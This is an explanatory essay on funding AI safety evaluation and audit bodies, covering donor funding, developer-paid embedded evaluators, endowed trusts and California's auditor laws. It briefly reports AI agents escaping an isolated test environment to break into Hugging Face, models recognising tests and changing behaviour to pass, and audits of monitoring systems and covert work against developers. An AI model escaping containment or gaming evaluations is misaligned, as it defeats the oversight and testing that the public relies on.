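# Paying for shared AI safety evaluation and audit bodies without concentrating power

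## What shared evaluation bodies do, what they cost and why funding them is hard

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Their staff test new models for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards, and outside organisations repeat some of that work. A shared evaluation or audit body is an outside organisation that examines several developers using the same methods, for the benefit of the public, governments and customers. It may be a charity, a private firm, an industry association or a state institute. All of these need income, and their funders gain power over them.

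Demand for such bodies rose sharply in 2026. Broadband Breakfast's *A Looming ‘Tokenocracy’ Threatens Regulators Ability to Govern AI* (2026) describes how, in July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts open-source models. In September, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to take in embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a developer with nearly the same access as an employee. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) notes that the whole practice still depends on the goodwill of a few companies. The promises did not settle who should pay for the work in the long run.

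### Evaluation and audit

Researchers usually evaluate a model by giving it questions or staged scenarios and studying its responses. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* describes some evaluations that measure what a model can do, for instance in hacking or biology. Others look for misbehaviour, such as lying or taking actions nobody assigned, and still others examine a company's safety procedures. After a bad result, the developer may add safeguards and test again, or postpone the release. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control over AI, told NPR that results are hard to extend beyond the test setting. Evaluators also worry that models increasingly recognise a test and adjust their behaviour to pass it.

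An audit goes further than testing a model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines it as rigorous third-party verification of a developer's safety and security claims, and evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards, based on deep and secure access to non-public information. If a model refuses in a test to write code for a cyberattack, an auditor would also want to know whether the public will get the same model, whether the company uses a version without the refusals internally, and whether managers followed the company's written rules when they approved the release. To find out, the auditor would examine training logs and decision records and interview staff.

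An audit can prove less when the auditor has to rely more on the company's word. Brundage and colleagues grade this using four AI Assurance Levels (AALs).

| Level | Duration | What the auditor can see | What may still escape | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of one model through an interface; some internal documents | Abilities that take skill to draw out; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
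| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Part of the model's inner workings; samples of training logs; staff in several departments | Undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models in full; continuous monitoring; any process or decision | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, short-notice inspections | Evasion methods that nobody has yet thought of | Several million dollars a year |

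Brundage and colleagues stress that the prices are loose guesses. In January 2026 they considered AAL-1 the peak of current practice, AAL-3 at least very difficult, and AAL-4 infeasible. They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as the near-term goal for the leading companies. Their conditions for AAL-3 require someone other than the audited company to pay the auditor. By their standard, the developer-pays model, in which the assessed company chooses and pays its own assessor, can therefore support auditing only up to AAL-2.

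### What a shared body would supply

Developers could each hire a separate auditor. The argument for sharing one is that some evaluation resources are wasteful to build several times, or lose their value once the developer owns them.

Tests are the plainest example. Two companies' safety scores mean little side by side if each company wrote its own questions. Good questions also wear out. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, express the power of a question to tell the best models apart as

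d = φ(θ − c) × (1 − z)

where θ is the question's difficulty and c the capability of the best current models. The term z, between 0 and 1, measures how far the question has leaked into training data or developers have tuned their models towards it. The function φ peaks where difficulty equals capability. A question that every new model answers correctly is therefore of little use, and so is one that defeats them all; a question with z = 1 is worth nothing. As c rises, somebody has to keep writing harder questions, and few experts can. A one-off grant buys a test with a short life, so a testing body needs money every year.

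Evaluators also share a need for secure access to models. Developers fear that their models will be stolen, and evaluators fear that a company that sees a test will train its model to pass it. Brundage and colleagues propose closed computing environments in which the auditor can test the model but not copy it, and the company cannot watch or influence the testing. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute, a government testing agency, have tried one such system with the software group OpenMined, though only on small models outside commercial use. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus*, a statement of research priorities, notes the same gap between the secure auditing infrastructure that is possible and what companies have put in place.

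People and computing power are scarcer still. Brundage and colleagues put the specialised workforce at a few hundred full-time staff worldwide. According to Hatheway's *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (2026), most researchers able to evaluate frontier systems work for the companies that build them, and private owners hold nearly 80 per cent of the world's AI computing power. The investigation of the Hugging Face attack illustrates the shortage. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that three outside researchers had six days on site in all, and that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents whose judgement they rated well below that of human researchers.

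Even so, the total cost looks manageable. At several million dollars a year each, AAL-3 audits of half a dozen developers would cost tens of millions, not counting shared tests and computing. Existing budgets are similar or smaller. Mint's *AI oversight* gives about £66 million a year for the British institute and $10 million for its American counterpart. AVERI, a new nonprofit that promotes auditing, was seeking $13 million to cover 14 staff, according to The Decoder. Brundage and colleagues think that in some cases a small industry levy could support a substantial expansion. It is harder to find a payer that has a reason to pay but no influence over the result.

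### Why the market pays too little

A public good is one that people can't be excluded from using and that one person can use without leaving less for others. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) gives a stable climate and the eradication of disease as examples. Published safety findings fit this definition well. If one developer pays to discover that a common safeguard fails, its rivals can fix theirs without paying for the research. Rivals also gain when an audit prevents an accident, since a disaster at one company can turn the public against the whole industry. Each firm therefore does best if the others pay, because it benefits while saving money and time. Blomquist and colleagues see the same temptation among states.

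People outside the industry have even more at stake but no say in decisions. Companies have less reason to spend on preventing harm when it is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates this market failure with victims of AI-generated intimate images, whose losses never appear in the developer's accounts.

Esposito and Zhang put the shortfall into a formula. Let B be the validity of a test, V(B) its value to society, I the investment in it and C(I) the cost. Society does best by investing until the benefit of a little more equals its cost:

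V′(B) × ∂B/∂I = C′(I)

A private test-maker collects only a fraction α of the benefit and stops earlier, where

α × V′(B) × ∂B/∂I = C′(I)

If α is one fifth, the maker stops spending when another dollar would still bring society five dollars of benefit. The result holds for any α below one, so it establishes that the maker spends too little, but not by how much.

Some of the benefits do go to the payer, however. Brundage and colleagues point out that a good audit can help a developer win government contracts, reassure business customers, buy insurance and provide evidence in court. These private gains explain why companies already pay for some assessment. But the gains come mostly from passing, so a company that buys an audit to show to customers has reason to prefer a lenient auditor, and an auditor who wants another contract has reason to be lenient. Scholl, in *Don't let independent AI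 audits provide a false sense of safety*, compares this with the years before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks took their loan packages to whichever rating agency would approve them.

Evaluators already feel pressure to be lenient. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* quotes the California legislator Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who says she hears from them, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in." Her account is second-hand, but the terms of actual tests are consistent with it. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biological capabilities, agreed to five business days with OpenAI's Astra model and received four, NPR found, although a standard that several evaluators have adopted says an independent evaluation often needs at least twenty. The market therefore produces too little assessment, and the private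 demand that exists encourages leniency.

### Ways to raise the money

Several instruments can fill the gap, and they differ in who must pay and what the payer gets.

- A **tax** is a compulsory payment to the state for its general purposes, like income tax. The legislature then votes some of the money to a body, usually each year, in what is known as an appropriation.
- A **levy** is a compulsory charge on a defined group of firms, set by law and spent on a stated purpose. American cattle producers, for instance, pay a dollar a head towards the promotion of beef.
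- A **user fee** pays for a particular service from a public body, as when a traveller applies for a passport.
- A **membership fee** is the price of belonging to an organisation, such as a motoring club, and a member can normally leave and stop paying.
- A **donation** is a gift, like money for a food bank. The donor buys no service but may attach conditions, and may not give again.
- **Dedicated revenue** is income that the law reserves for one body or purpose, outside the yearly budget contest, such as a fuel tax that can go only to roads. The term describes how the law protects the money, whoever pays it, so a levy or a user fee may also be dedicated revenue.

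In an appendix on "auditee pays" models, Brundage and colleagues describe ways to fund AI assessment. Philanthropy and payments from developers now support most assessment organisations. The alternatives they list are payment by insurers, a regulator-administered fund, payments from businesses that use AI in high-stakes or regulated sectors, an industry-wide levy managed by an industry body or an independent entity, and mixtures of these. They give most attention to insurers and regulators, and argue that an insurer wants an accurate audit because it loses money when it misjudges a risk. But they recommend none of the options, because there is little evidence on how the alternatives perform. The absence of general taxation from their list fits their preference for private auditors under public supervision.

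### Two dangers and four questions

Any of these arrangements can go wrong in two ways. The payer may control the findings, and the body or whoever controls it may gain power over who can build and release AI.

A company can control findings in subtler ways than paying for a good report. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements giving four outside assessors wide access to unreleased models, source code and training data, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, stresses that OpenAI can in many cases approve the members of the assessing team and choose which employees they meet. The contracts also contain protections. Under the terms quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI may ask one assessor, Apollo Research, to remove confidential material, but not merely because a finding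 is unfavourable.

More than 100 researchers and practitioners have signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which calls for evaluators to have full editorial control, no other significant business with the developer and no payment that depends on their findings. These conditions cover money from developers. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) objects that donors are payers too, and that many of the Forum's members grew on donations from effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with firm views about AI risk.

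If the law or large customers require a favourable assessment, the assessor gains power over the industry. It can hold back a product, and a government or dominant company that influences the assessor can hold back a rival's. Hatheway reports that in May 2026 the White House was considering early federal access to new models, with the National Security Agency among the possible overseers. She notes that a review would not necessarily have blocked a release, but she sees little improvement in letting intelligence officials under industry influence decide instead of chief executives. Esposito and Zhang argue that whoever controls the leading tests also controls the public account of AI progress, so even a body without legal powers has some influence. Brundage and colleagues want auditing to stay largely private, partly so that no single institution controls all oversight.

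Remedies for one danger can feed the other. An income that nobody can touch protects an evaluator who delivers bad news, and it equally protects a body that abuses its position. Four questions help to locate the control in any given arrangement:

1. **Who pays?** The answer should cover free computing and access as well as money.
2. **Who picks the assessor?** A company may pay the whole bill and still have no say in who examines it.
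3. **Who sets the standard?** An honest assessor can do little with a test that every product passes.
4. **Who can cut the money or dismiss the leadership?** This power can shape findings without anyone using it.

METR, a leading nonprofit evaluator, shows why the first answer is not enough. In its published disclosures, METR says it takes no payment from AI companies beyond free use of their products. But it also says that this free use and its work with unreleased models give it an incentive to stay on good terms with the companies, which decide whether to give it access again.

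## Evaluators funded by donors, companies and endowed trusts

In 2026 outside evaluation of frontier AI ran on voluntary money from donors and developers, and a funder could leave whenever its commitment ended.

### What donors give

METR began as ARC Evals, a team at the research nonprofit Alignment Research Center, and became a separate organisation in 2023. It received its first large grant a year later through the Audacious Project, a group of philanthropists convened by the conference organisation TED. The policy research institute RAND (2024) announced that the group had committed about $38 million to a joint RAND and METR programme to test each new generation of frontier models before release. METR's share was about $17 million, according to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024).

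In August 2026 METR announced commitments of around $71 million over the previous six months. CNBC compares this with the $13.6 million in contributions that METR's latest tax filing shows for all of 2024. Commitments may be spread over several years, so METR's yearly income may not have grown fivefold. But money was no longer its main constraint. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that METR had fewer than 50 full-time staff and that its chief executive, Beth Barnes, told Business Insider it was struggling to hire enough researchers despite the money raised.

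METR names many of its donors, including individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, foundations such as Pew, Packard and Schmidt Sciences, and two pooled funds with roots in effective altruism, Longview Philanthropy and Effektiv Spenden. It also receives some public money, through support from the UK's AI Security Institute and a small technical contract with the European AI Office. METR refuses company money, as well as donations made by or at the direction of employees of frontier developers.

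AVERI, the auditing nonprofit, sets a different limit on whose money it takes. Its founder, Miles Brundage, once led policy research at OpenAI and is the first author of *Frontier AI Auditing*. Fortune reported at the launch in January 2026 that AVERI had raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it wanted. Its donors included Coefficient Giving, a large foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy; Halcyon Futures, which backs new AI safety organisations; Fathom, a nonprofit that campaigns for licensed verification bodies; and the AI Underwriting Company, which works on insuring AI systems. AVERI also accepted gifts from current and former employees of frontier developers, as long as they were not executives. Brundage argued that these donors know the companies from inside and want more accountability. The risk is that current employees often own shares in their company and lose money if an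 audit goes badly. Fathom and the AI Underwriting Company, on the other hand, stand to gain if auditing becomes a normal requirement.

Refusing payment protects an evaluator only against the loss of that payment. METR told CNBC that it took no money from OpenAI for its report on the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI still controlled the records the report depended on. RBC-Ukraine's *Контроль замість безпеки*, summarising a Reuters investigation, reports that OpenAI changed the report's structure, tone and emphasis and removed non-public data. It also reports that the researchers maintained that their main conclusions were unchanged. An unpaid assessor could at least insist on those conclusions without risking a fee.

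### How far donor money is independent

Donors don't buy services from an evaluator and, unlike developers, have no product waiting for its approval. This is the main argument for donor funding, and METR says independent funding lets it choose its own research directions. The argument is weaker if a few donors provide most of the field's funding, because an evaluator that displeases one of them has few others to turn to.

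An evaluator's funding can be concentrated in one donor, as it is at Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI progress and builds tests of mathematical ability. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists a $22.7 million grant from Coefficient Giving in October 2026, which brings the foundation's listed grants since March 2025 to at least $34.6 million. This dependence is easy to see because Epoch AI publishes the size of every gift of $70,000 or more. METR publishes a broader list of donors, which does not include Coefficient Giving, but it omits the amounts, so outsiders cannot work out how much of its budget depends on any one donor.

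Some of the people who fund evaluators have also invested in the companies being evaluated. When Anthropic announced its first large funding round in 2021, it named Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, as the lead investor. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, also took part. Tallinn is the main funder of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose recommendations METR lists among its support. Schmidt co-founded Schmidt Sciences, another METR donor, and Moskovitz's fortune supplies most of Coefficient Giving's grants. METR's ban on gifts from developers' employees evidently does not cover gifts from foundations created by a developer's early investors.

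There are also personal ties. Xataka's *Qué es y quién está detrás de METR* notes that Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and the sister of its chief executive, Dario Amodei, is married to Holden Karnofsky, a prominent figure in effective altruism. Karnofsky co-founded Open Philanthropy and later joined Anthropic. METR has hired from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which is hard to avoid when so few people have the skills. The Amodeis have said they do not belong to the effective altruism movement, and Xataka does not claim they finance METR. Infobae's *Quién está detrás de METR* (2026) mentions David Sacks, a technology adviser to the Trump administration, in its account of the criticism of these relationships.

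None of this shows that a donor has changed a finding, and donors' interests could bias results in different directions. An Anthropic shareholder would profit if evaluators went easy on Anthropic and hard on its rivals, whereas a donor who fears that AI will cause a catastrophe may prefer alarming results about every company. METR's published work fits neither suspicion well. Its staff spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring systems in early 2026 and reported several new vulnerabilities, and a similar exercise at OpenAI in October did the same. But an evaluator that publishes criticism may still have left other questions unasked, and donors have most influence over which questions are asked because they decide which risks receive money before any test begins. If most donors worry chiefly about loss of control, an evaluator of discrimination or fraud may never be set up.

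Donors can also stop giving for reasons unrelated to the evaluator. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX had become a major source of money for AI safety before it collapsed in November 2022. The Alignment Research Center, which then housed METR's team, said it would return a $1.25 million grant from FTX's foundation because the money might morally belong to the exchange's customers.

Besides philanthropy, evaluators can raise voluntary funding from investors. Vals AI, a for-profit company that tests models on industry-specific tasks, announced $40 million in new funding in August 2026, according to CNBC, and grew from eight employees to about 30 within the year. Unlike donors, its investors expect a return, which the company must eventually earn from customers who want tests.

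### The September pledges and the White House accord

In September 2026 Dario Amodei pledged that Anthropic would host embedded evaluators, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, soon matched the pledge. Amodei said the evaluators should be able to publish key findings without editorial control.

Anthropic first chose to pay for evaluation itself. It announced that staff from Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, would test its safeguards and assess whether its models behaved as intended. According to CNBC, Anthropic said it would fund the work directly "given the importance and urgency of this work", but that in the long run the money should come from pooled or government sources. Anthropic thus adopted the developer-pays model as a stopgap. Funding the work directly is also hard to reconcile with the requirement that an evaluator neither own shares in the developer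 nor receive funding from it, which Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* describes in its account of Anthropic's programme.

Accenture also has a business interest in Claude, Anthropic's family of models. In December 2025 the two companies announced a partnership to sell services built on Claude and to train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use it. The AI Evaluator Forum's conditions exclude evaluators that do other significant business with the developer. A consulting firm that earns far more from selling a product than from assessing it has a reason to protect the product's reputation.

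Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House accord of 29 September, a one-page document that encourages each company to work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator but does not settle who pays. President Trump called it "morally binding", but it is voluntary, and RBC-Ukraine notes that it contains no clear instructions on how to carry out an assessment. A signatory can choose its own assessor, agree the scope privately and pay the bill, and still meet its commitment. The accord therefore gives evaluators more potential customers but no more bargaining power over any of them.

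That weakness soon became visible in the negotiations. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reports, citing two people familiar with the talks, that as late as 5 October both Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that embedded staff would carry trade secrets to a competitor. Proposals under discussion included having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring an evaluator embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. The second proposal would make staffing difficult in a field with a few hundred specialists and undo much of the benefit of a shared body.

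Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said that evaluators it had already worked with controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said that it did not seek to approve the full text of reports, that it routinely redacted confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose any major redactions.

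### The dismissals at OpenAI

In October, while these talks were going on, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers. A spokesperson told CNBC that they had violated company policies on "accessing and handling sensitive company information". Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed OpenAI had dismissed them because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their phones for messages to third parties. OpenAI rejected that description and said it was close to signing contracts with outside assessors.

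According to thezvi, all three had been closely involved with METR's report on the Hugging Face attack. This fits the researchers' account, but it also fits OpenAI's, because people who worked on the report handled sensitive material and had opportunities to share it. Outsiders cannot tell whether the dismissals were justified without seeing the messages and the policies at issue.

The effect on evaluation depends only partly on who was right. An assessor learns which records to request largely from employees, who depend on the developer for their salaries and often for valuable shares. Even an evaluator with fully independent funding can run short of evidence if employees believe they may lose their jobs for talking. RBC-Ukraine reports that more than 200 researchers have signed an open letter asking for independent assessments, broad access to models and protection for auditors against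 retaliation by the companies. That protection would not by itself cover employees who help the auditors.

### What the companies have signed since

Anthropic was the first company to give an outside evaluator employee-level access. Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that in October six METR employees received company computers, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors. They could not see customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can demand redactions within narrow categories. METR can publicly question a redaction without revealing what it covers.

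The funding also differs from that of the Accenture deal. Anthropic said that METR and other nonprofits planned to use their own funds to pilot elements of embedded evaluation. Donors therefore bear much of the cost of examining one of the world's most valuable private companies. Under this arrangement Anthropic does not pay METR, but the number of developers examined depends on how much donors are willing to give.

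OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements with four assessors. Their terms differ considerably from one another and from METR's at Anthropic.

| Assessor and developer | Subject | Access | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and company practices | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors | Narrow redactions, open to public challenge |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chemical and biological chapter of a risk report | Narrow review | Anthropic must approve publication |
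| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could covertly work against their developer | Six people for four months; selected models and training data | Staff conversations need OpenAI's attestation or independent proof before publication |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Saved versions of the model; training and monitoring records | Narrower scope than METR had proposed |
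| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | About six weeks; selected models and test results | No public results on models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | "Deep access", without further definition | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers |

Under Apollo's rule on conversations, if an engineer tells Apollo that a safeguard was switched off for a week, Apollo can publish this only after OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it from other evidence. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. Readers would then know that something was missing, but not what it was.

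Thezvi judges the agreements useful but well short of Altman's promise, because they are short pilots and give no access to OpenAI's internal messaging system. None of the four agreements covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. The three dismissed researchers also considered the terms a retreat. ITPro reports that OpenAI describes the agreements as a first phase, with more embedded work to follow, and says they support its commitments under the White House accord.

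OpenAI also supplies the computing and tools for the Apollo and Transluce assessments. Its general policy is to compensate assessors with funding or subsidised computing and never to tie payment to a favourable result, according to a summary by Stan Ventures, a marketing firm. Such a rule removes the most direct incentive to report favourably, but assessors may still want to be hired again. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that the real test was whether an auditor stops getting work after an unfavourable report.

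UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* reports that Anthropic has compared its arrangement with METR to bank supervision, in which examiners work permanently inside the largest banks. The physical arrangement is similar, but METR is at Anthropic by invitation. Bank examiners work for a public supervisor with legal powers, and a bank cannot decline their visit or negotiate its scope.

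### The AI Safety Fund

If developers are to pay for assessments without choosing and supervising their own assessors, an intermediary must control the money. The AI industry's own attempt at this is the AI Safety Fund. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded an association called the Frontier Model Forum in 2023. That October, the Forum announced the Fund with more than $10 million from the four companies and from donors including the Packard Foundation, the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, Schmidt and Tallinn. The Fund makes grants to outside researchers for work such as new evaluation methods, but it does not commission audits of particular companies.

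The Fund's first safeguard against interference was an outside administrator, the Meridian Institute, a nonprofit experienced in handling disputes and running grant programmes. A committee of independent experts, people from AI companies and experienced grantmakers advised it. Researchers could therefore receive company money without negotiating with a company. But the companies still had a say in the committee's advice, and no law or contract obliged them to refill the Fund.

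The Meridian Institute, the Fund's independent administrator, closed in 2025. The design had no provision for another independent administrator to step in, so the Frontier Model Forum, the association that represents the payers, took over management of the Fund. This may do little harm when the grants are for general methods, but the same arrangement for audits of the Forum's own members would bring back the conflict that the independent administrator was there to prevent, even if nobody intended it. The later proposal for a fund that assigns assessors to companies would need a more durable intermediary.

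The Fund is also small. Its initial funding would cover perhaps two or three years of one intensive audit at the prices Brundage and colleagues estimate. If the companies stop contributing, the Fund will finish its existing grants and close.

### Meta's trust for the Oversight Board

Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, gave up more control over its money. In 2019, when it was still called Facebook, the company committed $130 million to an irrevocable trust, from which it cannot take the money back. The trust funds the Oversight Board, a panel of outside experts that reviews the company's decisions to remove or keep posts. Trustees hold the money, approve the Board's budget and formally appoint its members. Under the Board's charter, they may dismiss a member for breaking the code of conduct, but not for the content of a decision.

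These rules protect the members well against punishment for a particular ruling. If the Board orders Meta to restore a post, Meta cannot withhold the members' pay that month or have them removed. But Meta shaped the Board at the start by writing the charter, choosing the first trustees and selecting the four co-chairs, who then helped choose the other members.

The trust is much weaker protection over a longer period, because it holds a few years' spending rather than a true endowment. A fund can support a body permanently only if yearly spending stays within its return:

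S = r × E

where E is the size of the endowment, r the yearly return after inflation and S the amount it can spend each year. At a return of 4 per cent, $130 million supports $5.2 million a year. The Board has cost several times that. Facebook expected the first payment to last about six years, and Meta added $150 million in 2022 and has since promised funding through 2027. In 2024 the Board cut staff to save money. Each renewal gives Meta an opportunity to reconsider, so members know that the company's goodwill matters even though it cannot touch the money already in the trust.

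By the same formula, an AI evaluator that spends $30 million a year would need an endowment of $750 million at 4 per cent. If METR invested all of the $71 million it raised in six months and spent only the return, it would have less than $3 million a year. The largest developers could afford a full endowment, but no funder could then discipline the evaluator by withholding money, so its trustees would need some other check.

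Meta also has means of controlling the Board other than money. The Board's rulings on individual posts bind the company, but its wider policy recommendations do not. In 2021 the Board complained that Facebook had not been fully forthcoming about a system that gave prominent users special treatment. In January 2025 Meta ended its fact-checking programme in the United States and loosened its rules on hateful conduct, changes that the Board later criticised as hasty and a departure from regular procedure. The trust kept the Board paid throughout, but it could not make Meta share information or consult the Board before a major decision. An AI evaluator with a similar trust would need separate rights to information and consultation.

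### The Health Effects Institute

The Health Effects Institute, a Boston nonprofit that studies the health effects of air pollution, is funded by two parties with opposed interests. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the motor industry set it up in 1980, after Congress made carmakers responsible for showing that their emission controls did not create new health risks. The EPA and the manufacturers have typically each paid about half of its core budget. Regulators could use evidence of harm to justify stricter limits, and manufacturers stood to gain from evidence of safety, so neither could rely on studies funded only by the other.

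Several layers separate the sponsors from the results. An independent board governs the institute, and a research committee of scientists chooses and oversees its studies. A separate review committee, whose members had no part in choosing or overseeing the study, examines the finished work and writes a commentary that is published with the report. Because the reviewers have no earlier decision to defend, they can more easily point out that a study was poorly designed. The institute publishes results whether or not they suit the regulator or the industry.

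The institute's best-known test came in the late 1990s. Two large American studies had linked fine particles in the air to higher death rates, and the EPA drew on them for new limits in 1997. Industry groups and members of Congress demanded the underlying data, which contained confidential medical information. Harvard University, whose researchers had run one of the studies, asked the institute to arrange an independent reanalysis. Half of the institute's core money came from an industry that had reason to hope for a different result, but in 2000 a new team with access to the data, led by the statistician Daniel Krewski, largely confirmed the original findings. The team also found that the strength of the link varied with factors such as education.

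One success in a bitter dispute is better evidence for the arrangement than anything from the AI Safety Fund or the Oversight Board, though it does not prove that the arrangement always works. The critics also got an independent check without getting the medical records, which shows a way to handle secrets.

The institute has no endowment. If either the EPA or the manufacturers withdrew, it would lose about half of its core income and the balance of funding that makes its work credible to both sides. The public half depends on money from Congress, so a new administration can withdraw it without disputing a finding.

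AI evaluation differs from air pollution research in two ways that limit what evaluators can borrow. First, an auditor of an unreleased model needs the developer to give access to its systems, whereas scientists can measure polluted air without a carmaker's permission. Second, joint funding works as a check only while the funders want different things. CNBC reports that President Trump has praised AI executives for their "tremendous self-policing". If a government mainly wants its national companies to move quickly, it and the companies would be on the same side even if each provided half of the money.

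## Audit laws under which the developer hires the auditor

A law that requires developers to hire their own auditors can give evaluators a steadier income than voluntary funding, without a public budget. The state can also create demand for voluntary audits by giving approved auditors an official seal. Developers will then pay for an audit if customers, insurers or courts take the seal seriously.

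A law requiring audits may still create only a small market. At the rough prices in *Frontier AI Auditing*, six developers each buying one AAL-1 audit a year would spend a total of $1.8 million to $3.6 million, far less than donors gave METR alone in 2024. An audit law therefore raises substantial money only if it also specifies how thorough the audits must be.

### Regulatory markets

The main theory behind these laws comes from Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. They proposed "regulatory markets" in 2023 because governments rarely have the technical knowledge to write detailed rules for AI or the speed to keep them current, and companies that write their own rules have little reason to make them strict.

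Under Hadfield and Clark's proposal, the government sets the outcome it wants, such as a maximum acceptable risk that a model will help someone build a biological weapon. It licenses private regulators, which choose how to achieve that outcome, and requires each developer to hire one. One regulator might rely on expert testing before release, while another might monitor how customers use the model. The regulators compete for developers' business, so each has a reason to find cheaper and less burdensome methods. The government checks whether they achieve the outcome and withdraws the licences of those that fail.

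The last step is the hardest to carry out for AI. A government can compare two lift inspectors by counting accidents. But a catastrophe may not happen for years under either a careful AI regulator or a careless one, so their records would look the same. Developers would still notice immediately which regulator was cheaper.

The nonprofit Fathom promotes a voluntary version. The government sets standards and licenses independent verification organizations (IVOs), and a developer certified by one gains partial protection from lawsuits. Hadfield and Clark would let private regulators impose meaningful penalties on a developer while keeping it as a client, a power that Scholl points out is missing from Fathom's proposal. Without it, an IVO's main sanction is to refuse or withdraw certification, and it may lose the client each time.

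SB 813, a California bill that Fathom sponsored, began along similar lines. Under an early version, summarized in *SB 813* (2026), a page by the nonprofit newsroom CalMatters, the state's attorney general would have approved private certifiers for renewable three-year terms. If a certified model injured somebody, the court would have presumed that its developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise.

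Such a presumption can be worth much more than an audit is likely to cost. If a developer faces a $500 million claim and a certificate lowers its chance of losing from 10 to 8 per cent, the certificate saves it an expected $10 million. The state creates this demand for audits without spending anything, but some victims who would have won compensation now lose their cases. The protection also gives developers another reason to seek a lenient certifier.

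### California's two laws

Lawmakers removed the presumption before SB 813 became law on 9 September 2026. They also dropped a plan for a separate standards commission. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) describes a commission of seven members, including two from businesses that develop or use AI, that would have written both a minimum standard and a more demanding one. The enacted law instead gives the work to the Government Operations Agency, an existing department under the governor. The agency must set up a process to select and regulate IVOs, consult working groups on standards and report to the Legislature. Each approved IVO must report every year to the agency and the Legislature.

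A companion law, AB 1405, covers a wider group of auditors. From 1 January 2029, anyone who sells or conducts an audit of compliance with California's AI laws must register with the same agency. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* lists the conditions. An auditor may not take a job if it has a financial, business or other interest that would reasonably be expected to impair its objectivity, and it may not review its own earlier work. It also may not assign anyone to an audit who was responsible for the subject of that audit at the audited company in the previous 12 months. Auditors must keep their reports and supporting documents for at least ten years.

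These rules would stop an engineer who left OpenAI in June from auditing her former project in September. But they apply only to audits of compliance with state law, so they may not cover an evaluator that a developer invites to study a wider risk. A 12-month gap is also a modest barrier in such a small field.

Neither law requires a developer to buy an audit, so developers can choose whether to use the licensed profession that California has created. Mondaq notes that under one of the laws an audit can help limit legal liability for harm caused by AI, so developers still have some incentive to buy one despite the loss of the presumption. A year earlier, lawmakers had responded to opponents' concerns by deleting a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53*, an analysis of the state's 2025 law on frontier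 AI.

Earlier versions of SB 813 let the state charge IVOs and applicants fees up to the reasonable cost of supervising them. The official summary of the enacted law no longer mentions that power, and the California Legislature's *SB 813*, a late text of the bill, contains no appropriation. Unless legislators provide another source of money, the agency will apparently have to pay for supervision from its ordinary budget. The auditors' register may be funded differently, since an early draft of AB 1405 by the California Legislature created an AI Auditors Enrollment Fund in the state treasury.

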